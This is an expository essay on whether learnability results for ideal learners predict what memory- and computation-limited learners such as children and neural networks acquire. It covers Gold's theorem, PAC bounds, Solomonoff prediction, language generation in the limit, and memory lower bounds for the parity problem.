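# Do results about ideal learners predict what learners with limited memory and computation acquire?

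## What ideal and resource-bounded learners are

Learning theory is the branch of mathematics and computer science that studies what a learner can work out from data and how much data it needs. A learner is any system that uses observations to arrive at an answer, such as a child, a statistical program or a neural network. Much of the theory concerns an ideal learner, which makes the best possible use of its data given its assumptions and has unlimited memory and computation. Children and neural networks are resource-bounded learners, meaning they have a fixed limit on memory, computation or both.

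Researchers have often drawn conclusions about bounded learners from results about ideal ones. The best-known case is the dispute over how children learn grammar. Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier observe in *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles* (2010) that children work out the correct form of constructions for which they seem to hear little or no direct evidence, and avoid simpler generalizations that would fit what they have heard. Many linguists concluded that children must bring some knowledge of language with them. One way to check is to ask whether an ideal learner without such knowledge could succeed from speech alone. Chater and Vitányi, in *‘Ideal learning’ of natural language*, concluded that it could, but added that such results "merely show that the information required to support learning is present in principle". A child might still be unable to extract that information.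 Their ideal learner could also have as much speech as it needed, while a child hears a limited amount.

A piece of knowledge is *learnable* if some learner of a specified kind would succeed in learning it, by a specified measure of success, given enough data of a specified kind. A learner has *acquired* that knowledge only if the learner actually has it after a particular course of learning.

### Hypotheses, priors and evidence

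A learner's hypothesis space is the set of answers it can consider. Perfors (2012) argues that any learner, human or computer, must have one built in. This requirement need not restrict the learner much, because the space can be enormous. For example, Chater and Vitányi's learner considers every computer program that might have produced the speech it hears.

Bayesian learners also attach probabilities to their hypotheses. Take an infant who hears the unbroken stream *lookatthedoggie* and has to find the words in it, a task that Pearl, Goldwater and Steyvers (2011), in *Online Learning Mechanisms for Bayesian Models of Word Segmentation*, gave to several computer models. Each hypothesis is one way of cutting up the stream: *look at the doggie*, say, or *lo oka t th edo ggie*, or a single long word. The prior is the probability that the learner gives each hypothesis before it has seen the data,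 and in these models it favours short words and a small vocabulary. The likelihood is the probability that the data would have if the hypothesis were true. Here it is 1 for any cutting that spells out the stream and 0 for anything else, such as *i like pizza*. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that everything adds up to 1, gives the posterior, the learner's probabilities after it has seen the data:

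P(hypothesis | data) ∝ P(data | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis)

All three ways of cutting the stream have a likelihood of 1, so the choice between them depends only on the prior. Two learners with different priors might cut the same sounds differently, and both could be ideal. This is why Pearl and colleagues describe ideal learners as optimal only given particular assumptions.

"No limit on memory or computation" also covers a range of cases. Chater and Vitányi's learner looks for the shortest program that reproduces everything it has heard, a search that no computer can carry out in general. The ideal learner in the word-finding study ran on an ordinary computer. It kept the whole collection of recorded speech in memory and reconsidered every possible word boundary 20,000 times. Its resources were finite, but close enough to unlimited compared with those of an infant, who hears each sentence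 once.

Positive evidence consists of examples of what belongs to a language, with no examples marked as wrong. A learner who has only positive evidence can make mistakes that no later correct sentence will contradict. In an example from *Identification of Probabilities* (Vitányi and Chater, 2017), someone who has heard *I like singing*, *I like to sing* and *I enjoy singing* might reasonably infer *I enjoy to sing*. The absence of that phrase from what the learner hears can count against it. If English allowed *I enjoy to sing*, the phrase should have turned up by now, so with every month of speech in which it doesn't appear, a Bayesian learner can give less probability to the grammars that permit it.

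How much data is enough depends on the learner's sample complexity, the number of examples it needs in order to succeed. For a finite hypothesis space H there is a standard formula, which *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms* uses:

m = (1/ε) × (log |H| + log (1/δ))

Here ε is the acceptable error rate in the final answer and δ is the acceptable chance that learning fails. A learner that picks any hypothesis consistent with m examples will meet both targets. With a million hypotheses and ε and δ both set to 1%, m is about 1,840 (using natural logarithms). With a trillion hypotheses, it is about 3,220. Because m grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, a huge hypothesis space is practical for an ideal learner but not for one that has to check the candidates one by one.

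### How training a neural network works

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each token that might come next. The loss is its average error in these predictions, and it is higher when the model gave less probability to the tokens that actually came next. Training usually starts from random parameters and proceeds by gradient descent. Each step takes a batch of examples, works out whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. After many steps training stops, and what the network has learned is the function its parameters then define. Most current language models are transformers, a design from 2017 in which a mechanism called attention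 lets the calculation at one position in a text draw on the other positions, with more weight on some than on others.

Such a network has no list of hypotheses and no explicit prior. Its expressivity, meaning everything its architecture can compute with some setting of the parameters, corresponds to the hypothesis space. Its inductive bias, a tendency to end up with some generalizations over others that fit the data equally well, corresponds to the prior. A Bayesian learner weighs all its hypotheses against one another, whereas a network in training has a single setting of its parameters at any moment and keeps adjusting it.

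### Parity: finding a hidden subset

The parity problem illustrates the difference between ideal and resource-bounded learners. Someone secretly chooses a subset of the positions in a string of n bits. The learner sees random strings, each labeled by whether the number of ones in the hidden positions is odd or even. It must then label new strings correctly, which requires finding the subset.

With three positions a person can solve it by hand. Let x₁ be 1 if the first position belongs to the hidden subset and 0 if it does not, and likewise for x₂ and x₃. Every example is then an equation in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0:

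| String | Ones in the hidden positions | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | odd | x₁ + x₂ = 1 |
| 011 | odd | x₂ + x₃ = 1 |
| 101 | even | x₁ + x₃ = 0 |
| 111 | even | x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 0 |

Comparing the equations for 110 and 111 gives x₃ = 1. Then 011 gives x₂ = 0 and 110 gives x₁ = 1, so the hidden subset is positions one and three. The string 101 added no information, because its equation is the sum of the equations for 110 and 011.

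With n = 20 there are 1,048,576 possible subsets. Each example carries at most one bit of information about the answer, as *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023) points out, so no learner can be sure of the subset from fewer than 20 examples. An ideal learner needs hardly more than 20. If it starts with equal probability on every subset, each example rules out either exactly half of those that remain or, like 101 above, none. It can find the answer directly by Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for simultaneous equations, without checking each subset.

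MacKay, in *Fountain codes*, analysed the same random equations as a way of sending files over unreliable connections. When there are as many equations as unknowns, and more than ten of each, the equations determine the answer with probability 0.289. With E extra equations, the chance that they don't is at most 2^−E. For the 20-bit puzzle, 20 examples are enough about 29% of the time, and 30 examples fail at most about once in a thousand. According to Raz (2016), in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*, elimination takes memory that grows with the square of n, which is something like 400 bits for n = 20.

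A limited learner may see the same 30 strings, or many thousands more, and still do no better than guessing.

### Four questions about the same data

Arguments about learnability tend to run four questions together:

1. Is the information in the data?
2. Can any procedure within the learner's budget extract it?
3. Can the learner represent the answer?
4. Does its actual learning process find the answer?

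An ideal-learner result settles only whether the information is there. For the 20-bit puzzle with 30 examples it almost certainly is.

Data can contain information that a learner with limited computation cannot extract, and cryptography depends on this. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages are highly informative about the opponent's plans by the standard definitions of information theory, since a reader with infinite computation could decrypt them, but a reader with an ordinary computer learns next to nothing. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, describe a case where a limited observer has, in one sense, more to learn than an unlimited one from the same data. In Conway's Game of Life, a few simple rules turn cells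 on a grid on and off, and recognizable shapes appear and travel across the grid. An unlimited observer can simulate the rules and doesn't need to learn the shapes, while a limited observer benefits from learning them and how they behave.

A learner with limited computation can learn parity if the labels are reliable and it has enough memory to store the equations it gets from the examples. Raz proved that with too little memory, the number of examples needed becomes exponential. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that researchers believe the computation needed rises steeply with the size of the hidden subset when even a tiny fraction of the labels is wrong.

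Representing a solution is easier than finding it by training. A small network can compute the parity of any subset of 20 bits if someone sets its parameters by hand. For harder tasks, whether a network can represent a solution is a research field of its own. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compares seven theories of what transformers can do. Six concern only whether some transformer could solve a task, and one deals with whether training would find that transformer.

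Parity shows that training can miss an answer even when the data contain the necessary information, the network can represent the answer, and some procedure can find it with little computation. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) explain in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that gradient descent performs poorly on parity, and the transformers that Altabaa and colleagues trained on it could not fit even their training examples.

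The mathematics of deep learning has a rough counterpart to this list. In *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) split a trained network's shortfall from the best possible predictor into three parts. Approximation error is the shortfall of the best network that the architecture allows, and it corresponds to representation. Statistical error arises because a finite sample only approximates the full range of cases, so it corresponds to the question of what is in the data. Optimization error is the gap between the network's training loss and the lowest training loss that any network of its kind could have reached, and it corresponds to the learning process. On average, the total shortfall is no larger than the approximation error plus twice the statistical error plus the optimization error. This bound has no term for whether a different procedure with the same budget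 would have done better. Many analyses also assume that the optimization error is zero, which treats a trained network as if it had unlimited computation.

### The positive and the negative prediction

Reasoning from ideal learners to bounded ones relies on one of two predictions. The positive prediction is that a bounded learner will acquire whatever an ideal learner can learn from the same data. This doesn't follow from the definitions, because what a bounded learner acquires also depends on its budget, representation and learning process. The parity puzzle is a counterexample. The prediction may still hold for many things that people care about, but only evidence about actual learners can show which ones.

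The negative prediction is that a bounded learner will not acquire what an ideal learner cannot learn. This seems true by definition, because an unlimited learner could always copy a limited one step by step and so should never do worse. Vitányi and Chater state that if no algorithm can learn something with unlimited data and computation, none can learn it under realistic limits. Linguists who argue for inborn grammar use the same inference in reverse. They reason that because children acquire a construction that an ideal learner without inborn knowledge could not, children must have inborn knowledge.

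The inference holds only under certain conditions, including that both learners have the same data. A theorem about learning from positive evidence alone does not apply to a child who can also see what people are talking about, or to a language model whose training text includes grammar books that mark sentences as wrong.

They must also make the same assumptions, and this condition is easier to violate than it seems. An ideal learner with a false assumption can do worse than a limited one, because it cannot copy the limited learner if that would mean departing from its own prior. One of the ideal learners in the word-finding study assumed that words occur independently of one another, which is false of English. Because it applied this assumption consistently, it treated common pairs such as *you want* as single words. Some memory-limited versions of the same model found the words more accurately.

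The measure of success also has to match. In the parity puzzle, a nearly correct answer is no better than guessing, since any wrong subset gives the wrong label for half of all strings. But a speaker who has only the rule for *enjoy* wrong still gets almost every sentence right. So a proof that no learner can identify a grammar exactly doesn't rule out children speaking it so well that nobody notices the difference.

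Finally, the result must concern typical cases. If every string in the parity puzzle had a zero in position 20, no learner could tell whether that position belonged to the subset, so even an ideal learner cannot learn parity in the worst case. With random strings, the chance of this in 30 examples is about one in a billion. Vitányi and Chater point out that negative theorems about language often rest on comparable cases, in which the learner is given a sequence of sentences that is built to mislead and that no parent would produce. The worst case can also concern the task instead of the examples. According to Shoshani and Shamir, the usual explanation of why gradient descent fails on parity shows only that every algorithm fails on some parity, which leaves open whether a particular one, such as the parity of the whole string, is hard.

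## Theorems about learners with unlimited memory and computation

E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that even an ideal learner with unlimited memory and computation cannot, in general, identify a language from examples of its sentences. Later theorems showed that such a learner can come to predict speech almost perfectly, or produce new sentences without mistakes. These results are all correct, and they reach different conclusions mostly because they define success differently.

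### Identification in the limit

Gold treated a language as a set of strings. The learner knows which class of languages the target belongs to and receives sentences of the target one at a time. The sentences can come in any order and can repeat, but every sentence of the target must appear eventually. After each sentence, the learner guesses which language is the target. It succeeds if its guesses are always correct from some point on, even if it never knows that it has succeeded. Gold called this identification in the limit. A class of languages is identifiable only if a single learner succeeds on every language in the class, whatever the order of the sentences.

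Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, show why this is difficult with an example in which whole numbers stand in for sentences. Suppose the possible languages are "every number from 0 up", "every number from −1 up", "every number from −2 up" and so on, together with "every whole number, positive or negative". An opponent shows the learner 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on until it guesses "from 0 up". The opponent then shows −1 and resumes counting upward until the learner guesses "from −1 up", then shows −2, and so on. If the learner never makes the expected guess at some stage, the opponent counts upward forever and the learner fails on that stage's language. If it makes the expected guess at every stage, every whole number eventually appears, so the target is "every whole number", but the learner has kept guessing other languages.

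The learner fails on positive evidence alone because later examples can contradict a guess that is too narrow but never one that is too wide. Negative evidence would remove this difficulty. A learner that is told whether each string belongs to the language can go down the list of candidates and always guess the first one that fits. Some example will eventually contradict each wrong candidate ahead of the right one. Gold proved that a learner given such labels can identify a very broad class of languages.

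The argument works for any class that contains an endless chain of languages, each inside the next, and one language made up of everything in the chain. Johnson (2004) proves this general result in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*. The regular languages and the context-free languages are two such classes, so neither is identifiable from positive evidence. Regular languages are those that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognize. Context-free languages come from rules that replace one symbol with a string of others, which allows phrases inside phrases.

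Johnson also corrects some common misreadings. The theorem does not depend on how complicated any one language is. Any single language is learnable in Gold's sense, since a learner that always guesses English is right whenever the target is English. Even an infinite class of languages can be learnable. If no two languages in the class share a sentence, a learner can identify the target from one example.

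In 1980 Dana Angluin proved that a class is identifiable exactly when every language L in it has a finite set of sentences T such that no language in the class contains all of T and is strictly narrower than L. Once the learner has seen T, it can safely guess L, because no narrower language in the class fits. "Every whole number" has no such set if the class also includes "every number from n up" for each whole number n. Any finite set of whole numbers has a lowest member, say −40, and "every number from −40 up" contains the whole set but is narrower than "every whole number".

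Every finite class of languages meets Angluin's condition, but even then there may be no number of strings after which the learner can be sure its guess is right. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give the case of two languages, one with all strings and one with only the strings of even length. A learner that guesses the second language until it sees a string of odd length will be right in the limit. But however many even-length strings it has seen, the language could still be the one with all strings.

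### The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument

Many linguists and psychologists took Gold's theorem as mathematical support for inborn grammar. They already believed that the speech children hear contains too little information to determine the grammar they end up with, an argument Noam Chomsky called the poverty of the stimulus. Johnson reconstructs the version based on Gold's theorem roughly as follows. If children learned language with general abilities alone, little would limit the languages they could consider, and so wide a class would contain the nested chains that make identification impossible without negative evidence. Yet children learn without negative evidence. Something must therefore restrict the languages they consider, and because this restriction is complicated and children need it early, it is probably inborn. Such a restriction could make identification possible. For example,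 if inborn grammar left only 20 yes-or-no choices open, there would be about a million possible grammars, and any finite class is identifiable.

The philosophers Fiona Cowie and Jesse Prinz replied that children have indirect negative evidence, because they can notice when a sentence they expected never occurs. Johnson shows that the theorem still applies, because it covers every possible learner, including those that keep track of missing sentences and those that prefer simple grammars. His own reply is that Gold and psychologists mean different things by "learnable". Gold's learner must arrive at exactly the right language for every possible order of sentences, but has no time limit. When psychologists say that children can learn a language, they mean that almost any normal child in almost any normal surroundings will end up with that language, or something close enough to it, by about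 the age of five.

Learnability in Gold's sense neither implies nor follows from learnability in the psychologists' sense. Children learn natural languages in the psychologists' sense, but Gold proved nothing about what that requires. Nobody has shown that natural languages are learnable in Gold's sense, since some bizarre order of sentences might prevent every child from learning them. Johnson compares the theorem with Gödel's proof that no calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic, a limit that has not hindered people who make calculators. This reply removes Gold's theorem as an argument for inborn grammar, but children might still need inborn grammar for other reasons, such as hearing too few examples of a particular construction.

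Chater (2004), in *What can be learned from positive data?*, objects that the logical argument for inborn grammar would prove too much. Scientists also have only positive evidence, since they observe what happens and are never told what could not have happened. By the same reasoning, he suggests, people would need an inborn "Cosmology Acquisition Device". Pointing out that cosmology took many people centuries, while nearly every child learns to talk in a few years, does not answer the objection. That difference concerns speed and reliability, and the logical argument was supposed to hold however much the child heard.

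### Approximately right, from random examples

Leslie Valiant's 1984 framework, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, relaxes Gold's demands. Examples arrive at random rather than arranged by an opponent. The learner may keep a small error rate, ε, and a small chance of failing altogether, δ, as in the earlier formula for the number of examples. But it must succeed after a number of examples fixed in advance.

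That formula has a short proof. If a hypothesis is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases, each random example contradicts it with probability greater than ε, so it fits all m examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such hypotheses, so the chance that at least one of them fits all m examples is at most |H| × e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives m = (1/ε) × (log |H| + log (1/δ)).

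For the parity puzzle with 20 positions, with ε and δ both at 1%, the formula gives 1,847 examples. That is far more than needed, because the formula allows for hypotheses that are wrong on only 1% of strings, while every wrong subset in parity mislabels half of them. We can therefore set ε just below one half, which reduces m to 37. The bound for random equations given earlier is tighter. With 27 examples, seven more than there are positions, the chance of failure is at most 2^−7, or about 0.8%.

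With 100 positions, the same bound gives 107 examples, even though there are about 10^30 subsets. A computer that checked a billion subsets per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. Valiant also wanted learning to take a practical amount of time, but the formula gives only the number of examples.

Language is still not learnable under the PAC criterion if the class of possible languages stays as wide as in Gold's result. For infinite classes, the number of examples a learner needs depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of examples that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. The VC dimension of the 20-position puzzle is 20. Chater and Vitányi cite Partha Niyogi's analysis that the VC dimension is infinite for almost any interesting class of languages, which means that no fixed number of examples is enough for every language in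 the class.

### Prediction and the simplicity principle

Chater and Vitányi count a learner as successful if it can predict what comes next in the speech it hears, even if it can't name the language. Their learner makes these predictions by looking for short descriptions of that speech.

A description consists of a grammar and the sentences encoded using it. A sentence with probability p under the grammar takes log₂(1/p) bits, so likelier sentences take fewer bits. *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* (Hsu, Chater and Vitányi, 2013) illustrates this with an imaginary language in which people endlessly repeat *Hi! Bye! Hi! Bye!* Under a grammar that allows the two words in any order, with equal probability, each word takes one bit. A grammar that requires them to alternate may take a few more bits to state, but the words then take no further bits, so the total description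 soon becomes shorter. The learner therefore drops the more permissive grammar, even though everything it heard was consistent with that grammar.

The same calculation shows how strongly missing sentences count as evidence. Chater's example is the English rule that subject and verb agree in number, which allows *the cow sings* and *the cows sing* but not *the cow sing* or *the cows sings*. A grammar without the rule allows roughly twice as many sentences, so it gives about half its probability to sentences that nobody says. A grammar with the rule can therefore give twice the probability to each sentence that people do say. Each sentence a learner hears doubles the odds in favor of the rule, and 20 sentences multiply them by 2^20, or about a million. Equivalently, the rule shortens the encoding of each sentence by one bit. Chater estimates that stating the rule takes tens or hundreds of bits.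 If it takes 100 bits, 100 sentences are enough to make up for that length, and he assumes that a three-year-old has heard several million sentences a year.

This works quickly because agreement matters in so many sentences. If the wider grammar gave only a thousandth of its probability to the forbidden sentences, each sentence heard would save about 0.0014 bits, and it would take about 69,000 sentences to offset the 100 bits needed to state the rule. Hsu and colleagues apply this kind of calculation to particular rules of English.

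Gold's learner cannot safely conclude that a sentence is ungrammatical because it hasn't appeared, since his opponent may withhold a grammatical sentence for as long as he likes. Chater and Vitányi imagine a language in which *goed* is correct but appears only after a billion examples of *went*. It would be reasonable for a learner to have ruled out *goed* by then, but this would still count as a mistake under Gold's rules. Chater and Vitányi instead assume that speech comes from some computer program that receives random coin tosses as input. This assumption is mild because sentences can depend on one another in any way that a program could produce, and the learner need not know anything about the program.

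The learner weights every possible program by the chance of producing it by typing bits at random, which is 2^−l for a program l bits long. It then predicts by a weighted vote of the programs that fit what it has heard. A program's length depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by no more than a fixed amount.

In 1978 Ray Solomonoff proved how well this works. Write the speech as a string of zeros and ones. At each symbol, take the difference between the learner's probability for a zero and the true probability, and square it. If s_n is the expected value of this squared error at the nth symbol, then

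s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + … ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ)

Here μ stands for the true probabilities of the speech, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces them. The learner considers this program among others and gives it a weight of at least 2^−K(μ), so it gives any text at least 2^−K(μ) times the text's true probability. If the learner encoded the whole infinite text using its own predictions, it would therefore use, on average, at most K(μ) more bits than someone who knew the true probabilities. Every prediction error adds some extra bits, and converting these into squared error gives the factor ln 2 / 2.

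Because the total is finite, the errors must shrink toward zero. Chater and Vitányi derive from this that the total probability the learner gives to ungrammatical next words is also finite, even over endless speech. If the learner uses its predictions to talk, what it says becomes indistinguishable from what other speakers say. In a textbook, Stephen Crain and Diane Lillo-Martin argued that children cannot learn constraints from positive evidence because constraints only rule sentences out. Chater and Vitányi reply that a learner that never mastered a constraint would keep making the same prediction errors whenever the constraint applied. Its total error would then grow without limit, which contradicts the theorem.

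The bound still allows many errors over a finite amount of speech. Suppose the shortest program for the speech around a child is 12 million bits long, or 1.5 megabytes. The total squared error can then be as high as 4.2 million. A learner whose probabilities were wrong by 0.1 at every symbol would reach that total only after 416 million symbols, or about 28 million words if each word has a 15-bit code. The limit on ungrammatical predictions is also loose. A learner that gives half its probability to ungrammatical words uses at least one extra bit per word, so a limit of 12 million bits could let it continue for 12 million words. Chater and Vitányi say only that children hear many millions of words a year.

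An ideal learner might do far better than this, since the theorem gives only an upper limit. The limit also covers everything that makes speech predictable, including facts about the world. A learner may acquire any one rule early, so the 100-sentence estimate for agreement is consistent with a limit in the millions for the whole language. But the theorem does not show what an ideal learner would know after hearing as much speech as a four-year-old has heard.

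Chater and Vitányi describe their results as asymptotic, meaning that they hold as the amount of speech grows without limit. Their results on grammatical judgments also assume that speakers never make mistakes. The ideal learner is uncomputable, so any real learner, including a child, could only approximate it. Chater and Vitányi say it is an open question how much this matters. At one extreme, limits on computation might cause only some loss of accuracy. At the other, a real learner might get almost nothing useful from the same speech.

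### Generation in the limit

Kleinberg and Mullainathan returned to Gold's setting, with its hostile opponent and no assumptions about probability, and changed only the task. Instead of naming the language, the learner produces a string after each example. It succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces is new and belongs to the target language.

In the whole-number example, the learner can do this by adding 1 to the highest number it has seen, because the result belongs to every language that could still be the target. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's full example also includes languages that go up in steps of 2, 3 or any other size. Two examples are still enough. If the learner has seen 5 and 11, the step must divide 6, so 17 must also belong to the language. The learner can keep generating correct numbers forever without finding out what the step is or where the language begins.

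They proved that some learner can do this for every class of infinite languages that can be arranged in a list. Generating from the first language on the list that fits the examples can fail. As *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains, if that language is wider than the target, no example will ever rule it out. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) outlines a method that works. In each round, the learner looks a little further down the list and picks out languages that fit all the examples so far and form a chain, each contained in the one before. It then generates from the narrowest language it has reached in the chain. After enough examples, the target is in the chain permanently. Every language after it in the chain is contained in the target, so strings generated from those languages belong to the target too.

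Because of this caution, the learner may produce strings from an ever smaller part of the language and still count as successful. A person who had learned English in this sense might speak only in sentences about one cat. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call this a tension between validity and breadth. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues, 2026) reports that many ways of requiring breadth make the task as hard as identification, or nearly so. It also shows that a form of generation without breadth remains possible even when the learner has no memory of past examples.

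### How many examples generation needs

If the class of languages is finite, there is a fixed limit on how many examples Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner needs. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) stresses that this limit depends only on the class, not on which language is the target or the order of the examples. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues worked out how large it can be in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2026).

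One of their constructions uses two languages over ten symbols, numbered 1 to 10. The first language consists of the strings in which each odd symbol appears at most once and each even symbol at least once. In the second, the roles are reversed. Both languages are infinite, but they share only the 10!, or 3,628,800, strings in which every symbol appears exactly once. An opponent can show the learner all of these first. The learner then has no safe choice, because any new string is missing from at least one of the languages, and that one may be the target. In the worst case, the learner therefore needs 3,628,801 examples to choose between two languages that can each be described in a sentence.

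In general, the learner needs many examples when some of the languages share a large but finite number of strings. The number it needs is one more than the size of the largest such overlap. This limit comes from the information in the examples, so it applies to every learner, including one with unlimited memory and computation.

How large the overlap can be depends on the kind of language:

- The ten-symbol languages belong to the locally threshold testable languages, in which membership depends on how a string begins and ends and on how often certain short pieces occur in it. For finite families of these, the number of examples grows exponentially with the size of the descriptions.
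- For regular languages the growth is doubly exponential, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially with the number of languages. Arenas and colleagues construct four languages for which 2^81 examples, about 2.4 × 10^24, are not enough. The machines that recognize them are small.
- For context-free languages, no program can take any two grammars that generate infinite languages and work out a sufficient number of examples, although such a number exists for every pair.

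The proof for context-free languages uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing showed that no general method can answer it. Arenas and colleagues take an arbitrary program and build two grammars from it. A string belongs to both languages only if it records the program's run from its first step until it stops. Neither grammar can check the whole record alone, so one checks the odd-numbered steps and the other checks the even-numbered steps. Each step is followed by a marker that can be either of two symbols. If the program stops after t steps, the two languages therefore share exactly 2^t strings, and a learner needs more than 2^t examples.

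Suppose some method could calculate a sufficient number of examples, m, from the two grammars. Then 2^t would have to be less than m, which limits t. Anyone could run the program up to that limit, and if it had not stopped by then, it never would. This would solve the halting problem, so no such method exists.

These results can also hold for classes that are identifiable in Gold's sense. A pattern language consists of all the strings produced by filling in a template. For example, the template *XX* produces every string that consists of a shorter string written twice. Angluin showed that pattern languages are identifiable in the limit, but Arenas and colleagues found pairs of them for which the number of examples needed for generation grows exponentially with the length of the template.

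These figures also describe the worst case. The ten-symbol learner needs millions of examples only if every string it sees fits both languages. It could identify its language from a single string with a repeated symbol. If examples were drawn at random and half of them had a repeated symbol, the chance of seeing no such string in the first 20 would be about one in a million. Arenas and colleagues suggest that generation may be practical where the overlaps between realistic languages are small, but they leave open which languages meet that condition.

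## Theorems about learners with limited memory or computation

The learners in the previous theorems keep every example they have seen and have unlimited time to compute an answer. Other theorems concern learners with limited memory or time. Mathematicians have proved, without relying on unproved assumptions, that some things take a lot of memory to learn. Most proofs that something takes a lot of computation to learn do rely on an unproved assumption.

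### Memory and the parity puzzle

Gaussian elimination solves the parity puzzle from few examples, but the learner has to store equations while it works. With n positions, an equation takes n + 1 bits, one for each position and one for the label. An early equation rarely gives the value of any single position, so the learner must keep it until it has enough others to solve them together. It may have to store n equations, which take n(n + 1) bits, or 420 bits for 20 positions.

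Raz describes a version that needs about a quarter as much memory. The learner rearranges its equations as it goes, so that after k useful examples each of the first k positions appears in exactly one equation. Because that part of the pattern is fixed, the learner doesn't need to store it, and each equation takes n − k + 1 bits. The total, k(n − k + 1), peaks about halfway through, at 110 bits for n = 20 positions. This version needs more examples. The learner uses its stored equations to remove the first k positions from each new example, and the example is useful only if position k + 1 remains. That happens half the time, so the learner needs about 40 examples.

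A learner can use far less memory by guessing. It holds one candidate subset, which takes 20 bits, and moves on to the next as soon as an example contradicts it. It takes two examples on average to contradict a wrong subset, and the learner typically goes through half a million wrong subsets, so it needs about a million examples.

Raz proved that any learner with less than n²/25 bits of memory needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with n. *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* gives a lower bound of 2^(n/25) examples.

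The proof treats a learner with b bits of memory as a machine with 2^b possible states. To reach a state that records a particular set of n/5 equations, the learner must receive examples that happen to fit those equations, and the chance that a random example does so shrinks exponentially with n. It needs about n/5 such examples, so its chance of ever reaching that state is roughly 2^(−cn²) for some constant c. A learner with far fewer than 2^(cn²) states will therefore probably never reach any state in which it has recorded that many equations. Most of the proof shows that the learner cannot avoid this limit by storing something other than equations.

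The theorem has no practical content for the 20-position puzzle, because it implies only that a learner with less than 16 bits of memory needs at least two examples. With 1,000 positions, a learner with less than 40,000 bits (5 kilobytes) needs more than a trillion examples. Elimination needs about 2,000 examples and 250,000 bits (31 kilobytes).

The theorem also assumes that the learner sees each example only once. An infant hearing speech is in roughly this position, but a neural network may go through its training data several times. According to *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023), if a learner sees the examples twice and its memory grows more slowly than n^1.5, the number of examples it needs still grows exponentially with the square root of n. With a very large number of passes, on the order of n^(log n), memory proportional to n is enough.

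Moshkovitz and Tishby (2017), in *Mixing Complexity and its Applications to Neural Networks*, applied results of this kind to neural networks. Gradient descent uses a batch of examples to adjust the parameters and then discards the batch, so the network's memory of its data is limited to its parameters. They considered classes of hypotheses in which the labels look almost random, meaning that any large group of hypotheses gives a positive label to about half of any large group of examples. A learner with little memory cannot distinguish many different histories of examples, so in these classes most hypotheses look about equally likely to it. Parity is one of these classes, and so are almost all classes picked at random. Thresholds on a line, where everything below some unknown point has one label and everything above it has the other, are an easy class. The learner needs to remember only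 two numbers, the highest known to be below the threshold and the lowest known to be above it.

Moshkovitz and Tishby conclude that neural networks cannot learn most classes, but their theorem covers only very small memories. For parity on strings of n positions, it applies to learners with at most about 1.25n bits, and a network with just one 16-bit parameter per position has 16n bits. Raz's bound covers learners with less than n²/25 bits, but a network with a billion 16-bit parameters falls below that limit only when the strings are longer than about 632,000 positions. Lack of memory therefore cannot be why large networks fail on parity with 20 or 50 positions.

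### Generating and identifying with little memory

A learner of parity must find the single right answer exactly. Generation in the limit only requires the learner to produce new strings of the target language, and this needs no memory. Kleinberg and colleagues consider a learner that sees one example at a time, responds to it and forgets it. Because this learner cannot tell which strings it has already seen, it responds with an infinite set instead of a single string. It succeeds if, from some point on, every set contains only strings of the target language.

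The learner numbers all possible strings and all candidate languages. When it sees string number x, it takes the languages among the first x that contain the string and intersects them in order, stopping before the intersection becomes finite. It then outputs the strings in that intersection. Suppose the target is the tenth language. The output can be wrong only if the learner stops before including the target, either because the string's number is below ten or because the languages containing the string, among the first ten, share only finitely many strings. There are finitely many such combinations of languages, and each shares finitely many strings, so only finitely many strings lead to a mistake.

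The proof needs one condition, that no example recurs forever. Otherwise an opponent could show one of the bad examples on every second turn, and the learner would make the same mistake each time. The condition doesn't fit ordinary speech very well, although Kleinberg and colleagues call it mild. People never stop saying *thank you*, and a learner without memory would respond to it in the same way every time.

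Lack of memory also reduces how much of the language the learner can safely produce. Suppose there are five candidate languages, each a set of whole numbers that depends on the remainder after division by 6:

| Language | Remainders of the numbers it contains |
|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 2 |
| B | 0, 3, 4 |
| C | 1, 3, 5 |
| D | 2, 4, 5 |
| E | all |

The target is E, and the learner sees 12, which has remainder 0. The target could be A, B or E, and the only numbers in all three are the multiples of 6. A learner that cannot remember anything else must keep to those, which make up one sixth of E. The same thing happens with every other example, because each remainder belongs to a different pair of the smaller languages. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that 1/6 is the best coverage that a memoryless learner can guarantee for every set of five languages. For k languages, the guarantee is

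1 / C(k − 1, ⌊(k − 1)/2⌋)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 21 languages it is 1/184,756.

Remembering the most recent examples doesn't improve this guarantee, however many the learner remembers. The opponent can separate informative examples with longer and longer runs of filler, meaning examples that belong to all five languages and so don't help distinguish them. Eventually the runs are longer than the learner's memory, and from then on the learner never remembers more than one kind of informative example at a time.

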